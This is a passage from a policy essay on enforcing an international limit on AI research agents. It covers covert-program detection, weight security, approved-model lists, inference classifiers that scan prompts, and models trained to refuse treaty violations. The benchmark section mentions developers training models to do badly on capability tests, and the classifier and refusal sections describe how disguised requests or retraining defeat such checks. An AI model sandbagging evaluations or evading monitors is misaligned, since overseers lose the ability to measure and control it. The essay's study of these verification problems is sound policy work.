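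Baker and colleagues are more cautious about people as a source of evidence. They say it is unclear how well whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work would perform, because all three depend on how many accomplices a state has and how well they keep secrets. They are optimistic that states could eventually verify an agreement by combining these methods with three kinds of technical monitoring, most of which still needs substantial research. But their analysis concerns thousands of chips used for several months, which is a larger scale than a cluster of 1,000 chips.

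Readers of *AI 2040: Plan A* and its authors have also disagreed in public about the danger of covert projects. One participant estimated a more than 70 percent chance that espionage would uncover such a project in a world where the leading powers had already dismantled the supply chain for advanced chips and would probably bomb any project they found. This participant doubted that either the United States or China would try. Another replied that each would still have an incentive to cheat, since a more powerful AI than its rival's would give it an advantage.

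In the leak model, if leaks were the only way to find a three-year program, a 70 percent chance of detection would require a p of about 0.08 percent for a staff of 500 and about 4 percent for a staff of ten. Four percent is eight times the illustrative value and far above anything Grimes estimated. For a program with 1,000 chips and ten carefully chosen people, 70 percent therefore seems too high unless spies or inspectors can find the cluster itself. It is more plausible for a program with 500,000 chips, which would have to hide as much electricity demand as a power station supplies and would involve many people whom agents can't replace.

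## What an agreement could do to keep the limit in place

A program with ten staff and 1,000 chips might go undetected for years, so governments would want ways to hold it back that don't depend on finding it. One is to keep good research agents scarce, so that a cheater still needs experts. Researchers have proposed several measures for this, each affecting a different way of getting or running an agent.

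| Measure | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training research-capable models | Getting a better agent by any route | Agents that already exist |
| Weight security | Theft | Downloads, and a state's own laboratories |
| Limits on publishing weights | Downloading new models | Models already published |
| Approved-model lists | Running other agents on declared chips | Hidden chips |
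| Inference checks | Banned research on declared chips, including a provider's | Hidden chips |
| Models that decline to break treaties | Using a provider's agents | Weights that a state can retrain |
| Defenses against distillation | Copying a provider's model | Answers already collected |

### Models that never learn AI research

The most direct measure is to stop developers from building better research agents. Scher suggests that an agreement could limit code to 5 percent of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below some threshold on AI research benchmarks. Inspectors would sort the training data into code and other material, then test the model. This would affect every route at once, because a covert program couldn't rent, download, distill or steal a better agent if no one had built one.

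Scher gives 5 percent as an example and doesn't estimate how well a model trained under that cap would write code. Because the cap is a share of the training data, the amount of code it allows grows with the dataset. A model trained on ten trillion tokens could still learn from 500 billion tokens of code. The cap would also have to cover post-training, since a few days of it can make a model much better at coding, as DeepSWE showed.

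The benchmark ceiling has a different weakness, which Scher acknowledges. Nobody can currently establish an upper bound on what a model can do, because a test only shows what it did with the tools and effort the testers gave it. If the ceiling were 40 percent on PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 5 would fall under it with its ordinary score of 34.1 percent but exceed it in the Locus harness, where it scores 44.7 percent. A developer might also train a model to do badly on the test. Inspectors could use the best available harness, fine-tune the model before testing it, and set the ceiling well below the level that worries them, but they would still be guessing how much a cheater could improve the model's performance later.

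Setting the ceiling below what published models can already do would also achieve little. A cheater would use one of those models, and only law-abiding users would be limited to something weaker.

### What programmers would lose

Strict versions of these limits would be expensive because they would also restrict ordinary uses of coding agents, which are among the most widely used AI products. An agent that fixes bugs in a banking app uses many of the same skills as one that fixes a training program.

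Developers can remove some kinds of dangerous knowledge from a model by filtering its training data. In research cited by IFP, removing a tiny fraction of the data left models without strong abilities in a narrow subject, such as dangerous virology, but no worse at unrelated ones. Code is probably too large and useful a part of the data for filtering to work as well on coding ability.

Weaker coding agents would also hold back some safety work. IFP suggests using AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of insecure open-source code into Rust, a programming language that prevents whole classes of security flaws. Inspectors would need capable agents too. One of Scher's main proposals for monitoring AI companies is to have AI review their code for banned research, and a model that is weak at AI research would do this badly.

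An agreement that limited only new agents would avoid much of this loss. Companies could keep serving their existing models, so programmers would keep the tools they use now but miss out on future improvements.

States could make the limit still less burdensome by allowing better coding and limiting research judgment, which a covert program would have the most trouble getting from either agents or people. Existing tests measure coding much better than judgment, so inspectors would have difficulty enforcing such a limit. Judgment is probably still the better target, since good coding agents are already available to everyone.

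### Guarding the weights

Better security would make model weights harder to steal. IFP recommends that the US government write security standards for protecting weights and test them in its own data center. It cites RAND estimates of $37 million to $50 million for a proof of concept and $277 million to $345 million for a larger version. RAND judged with high confidence that such a data center could protect weights for five years with existing hardware.

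Scher thinks corporate security is unlikely to stop a determined state, and IFP says no commercial AI data center comes close to the highest security level. Companies would struggle to reach that level everywhere, because they serve their models to many customers from many sites. But they could keep their strongest unreleased models, which a cheater could get only by stealing them, in a few secure facilities.

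Ordinary security doesn't protect weights from the government of the country where they are stored. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart suggest confining a model's weights to one or a few registered data centers, with security strong enough to stop even the host country from secretly removing them. They estimate this would take one to five years to develop. Other countries would have to help design the security, and IFP warns that some of the equipment inspectors need could give attackers new ways in.

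### Limits on publishing weights

An agreement could also forbid developers to publish the weights of capable models. This would not affect models that are already public, so it is most useful if it starts early. If time horizons double every four months, open-weight models' time horizons would be 25 to 50 percent as long as the best model's when a halt begins, but only 3 to 6 percent as long if developers had stopped publishing a year earlier.

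The case for open-weight release is strong, however. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) credits openness with winning Chinese developers trust, users around the world and a competitive position against American companies, though at the cost of revenue. Users of open-weight models can keep their data private and don't risk losing access. Outside researchers also need the weights for tests such as PostTrainBench.

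A narrow rule would preserve many of these benefits. Developers could still publish small or specialized models, along with any that are no better at AI research than those already public, since one more model of that kind would help a cheater very little.

China has proposed a rule, mainly to protect intellectual property and state security, that might limit publication. On October 16, 2026, two ministries published a draft that would require a license to export the weights and core technology of leading AI models. It would cover a model that took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's leaders, which could mean a top-ten place on a single measure. Companies had to start registering such exports immediately, while the ministries took comments on the draft. The rule would exempt technology that is already public. As ChinaTalk explains,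 it is less clear when sharing a model counts as an export, although the registration form suggests the ministries have open release in mind.

The compute and size thresholds would miss some of the best open-weight agents. According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached 10^26 FLOP, and no Z.ai model has more than two trillion parameters. These models include GLM-5.2, which did well on PostTrainBench. The rule would cover a model like this only if regulators counted it among the world's leading models.

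The United States, by contrast, formally removed its export control on model weights in November, having never enforced it, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). In any case, an export rule only keeps other countries from getting the agents, and the government that issues the licenses can still use the weights itself.

### What declared chips may run

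States could also control which models run on the chips that inspectors monitor, since some limits on training would not affect agents. Scher and Thiergart describe wiring a data center so that groups of 128 chips can exchange only about one megabit of data per second. This would make large training runs extremely slow, but the same chips could still run agents efficiently because text takes up so little bandwidth.

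An agreement could control the agents by letting declared chips run only approved models. Scher thinks a list of permitted models would work better than a list of banned ones, because inspectors can't rule out that an unfamiliar model is able to do AI research. The list would burden legitimate users, since each fine-tuned model would count as a new one and need approval. Proving which model a chip is running is also difficult with today's proprietary hardware and software. Scher notes that the closest precedent, the digital locks that restrict the use of media and software, has a poor record. But even an imperfect list would make declared chips riskier for a cheater, who would have to keep getting past it for as long as the covert program used those chips.

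Inference checks would use classifiers to scan users' prompts, the agents' use of tools and the models' answers for signs of banned research. This would make it harder for a covert program to rent agents from a foreign provider. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the checks could add less than 10 percent to the cost of running a model, and many AI companies already use similar filters for other purposes. To protect secrets, one country could build the classifier and the other could run it, and the classifier would output only whether each item was permitted. A multinational committee would then examine flagged items on isolated computers.

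Scher and Thiergart point out that the classifier could miss most violations and still be useful. If it catches each banned request with probability s, then

chance of catching at least one of n requests = 1 − (1 − s)^n

If a classifier had only a 1 percent chance of catching each request from a covert research project, it would catch at least one of 500 requests 99 percent of the time, and a project would involve far more than 500. This calculation assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent. Someone who managed to disguise one request could probably disguise the others in the same way, and the chance of detecting the project would stay near 1 percent.

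False alarms are another difficulty. If a provider handles 100 million requests a day and the classifier wrongly flags one in 100,000, the committee has to examine 1,000 innocent requests a day. The definition of a violation also matters. Scher and Thiergart note that a ban on a whole subject is easier to enforce than a ban on one use of it. A classifier could probably recognize AI training code quite well, but developers of medical and industrial AI, which would still be legal, write much of the same code.

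Approved-model lists and inference checks do not reach hidden chips, so their main effect is to make a covert program run its agents on its own hardware. A cluster of 1,000 hidden chips can run 125 eight-chip experiments at a time if the agents run elsewhere. If each experiment also needs an agent that takes up ten of the hidden chips, the number falls to 56. If the agent needs only a twenty-first of a chip, the cluster can still run 124. The measures would therefore hurt a program whose agents need many chips but hardly affect one with efficient agents.

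These measures would also not cover some legal chips. The MIRI draft treaty lets owners keep 16 chips undeclared. At DeepSeek's efficiency, those chips could run more than 300 agents, although a cluster that small would probably run a large model less efficiently.

### Models that decline to break treaties

Countries could also agree to train their models to refuse to help anyone violate an international agreement. Developers already train models to follow written rules of behavior, so Scher and Thiergart expect this to add little to training costs and nothing to the cost of running a model. It would mainly affect covert programs that pay for access to foreign agents, because those agents would refuse to do the work.

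This works better for a model on a provider's servers than for one whose weights a state holds. The provider controls the model's training, can add separate filters, and can fix weaknesses as people find them. It can also notice when a customer keeps trying to get around a refusal. A state that has the weights can retrain the model, test it as often as it likes without anyone watching, and keep the version that complies.

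Researchers are trying to make models that resist such retraining. Scher and Thiergart say most of this work assumes an attacker with less than 1 percent of the computing power used for the original training, while a state might use more than 100 percent. For DeepSeek's V3, 1 percent is about 28,000 chip-hours, which a cluster of 1,000 similar chips could supply in 28 hours. The same cluster could supply the full amount in less than four months.

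Even hosted models don't follow their rules perfectly. Scher and Thiergart thought that a large research effort could make the models of their time reliably resist manipulation within a few years, but that this might be far harder with advanced models. It is also harder to train a model to follow a treaty than a fixed rule, such as never helping to make biological weapons, because governments may amend the treaty.

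Some governments may refuse for political reasons. They might worry that a model would put the treaty ahead of their national interests, especially if they thought another country had secretly exempted its own models. To check for exemptions, inspectors would need extensive access, because they would have to repeat parts of the training and confirm that the resulting model was the one in use. States could still adopt the rule before they can verify compliance, since it requires little of them and would at least stop some users of hosted models.

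### Making distillation harder

Providers can make their models harder to copy. IFP recommends that the US government let AI companies share information about suspected distillers without fear of antitrust lawsuits, and help them develop common safeguards. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic now stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes the model's reasoning harder to extract. Honest developers lose some flexibility as a result.

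An agreement could go further by limiting how much AI-generated data developers may train on, or which models may produce it. Scher suggests both, but inspectors could apply these limits only to training they know about. The limits would also affect ordinary developers who train on such data.

China has little reason to agree to strict limits. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that the government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries the review, also describes July talks in Chengdu where American officials complained about the practice. Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. That month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly threatened sanctions over covert, large-scale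 distillation. By mid-October the United States had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its trade blacklist over the practice.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but not about limits on research agents. In September 2026 they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official statements, which each say that the countries will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and do not mention restrictions on models or chips.

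IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research and to discuss which verification technologies each country would accept. American and Chinese companies both signed a set of voluntary safety commitments in Seoul in 2024, which is a modest precedent. Preparing now would save time later, because many of the necessary tools don't exist yet.

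Progress has been slow. Before the presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover shared testing methods and a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods could eventually help inspectors enforce a limit on research ability. After the meeting, Bessent said Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this commitment, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

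Trump has been inconsistent about regulation. He declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, but he also said that he and Xi both want regulations, according to a report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the US-China relationship can support.

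### Relying on chip controls alone

Chip controls have some advantages over all of these measures. Governments would not have to define AI research, read people's prompts or weaken their coding tools. A cheater also needs chips no matter how it gets its agents, and would still need them if agents could do all the research.

Losing access to chips seems to slow even a developer with plenty of experts. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot usually goes six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. This is the company's own forecast, and the time between releases is only a rough measure of progress.

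But controls strict enough to slow training may still leave enough chips for a large workforce of agents. In November the United States began requiring licenses for chips in foreign data centers that give Chinese companies more than a certain amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 H100s. At the earlier range of one twenty-first of a chip to ten chips per agent, that many chips could support from 75 to nearly 16,000 agents.

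Chip controls are also incomplete. IFP estimates that US and allied controls on chipmaking equipment give the United States a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI computing power. Its advantage in the computing power each country can use is only about tenfold, because China also gets access through approved sales, smuggling, foreign chip factories and cloud services. Better algorithms also reduce the advantage. IFP says training may be getting at least ten times more efficient each year, and at that rate even a hundredfold advantage in chips amounts to a lead of no more than two years. A ban on AI research would slow these efficiency gains.

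Limits on agents are most useful as an addition to chip controls while agents still lack research judgment, because a cheater with enough chips may then have nobody who can choose its experiments well.

States could introduce most of these measures when an agreement begins, or tighten them afterwards. But to keep the next generation of research agents away from cheaters, they would have to restrict the publication of weights before the agreement begins.
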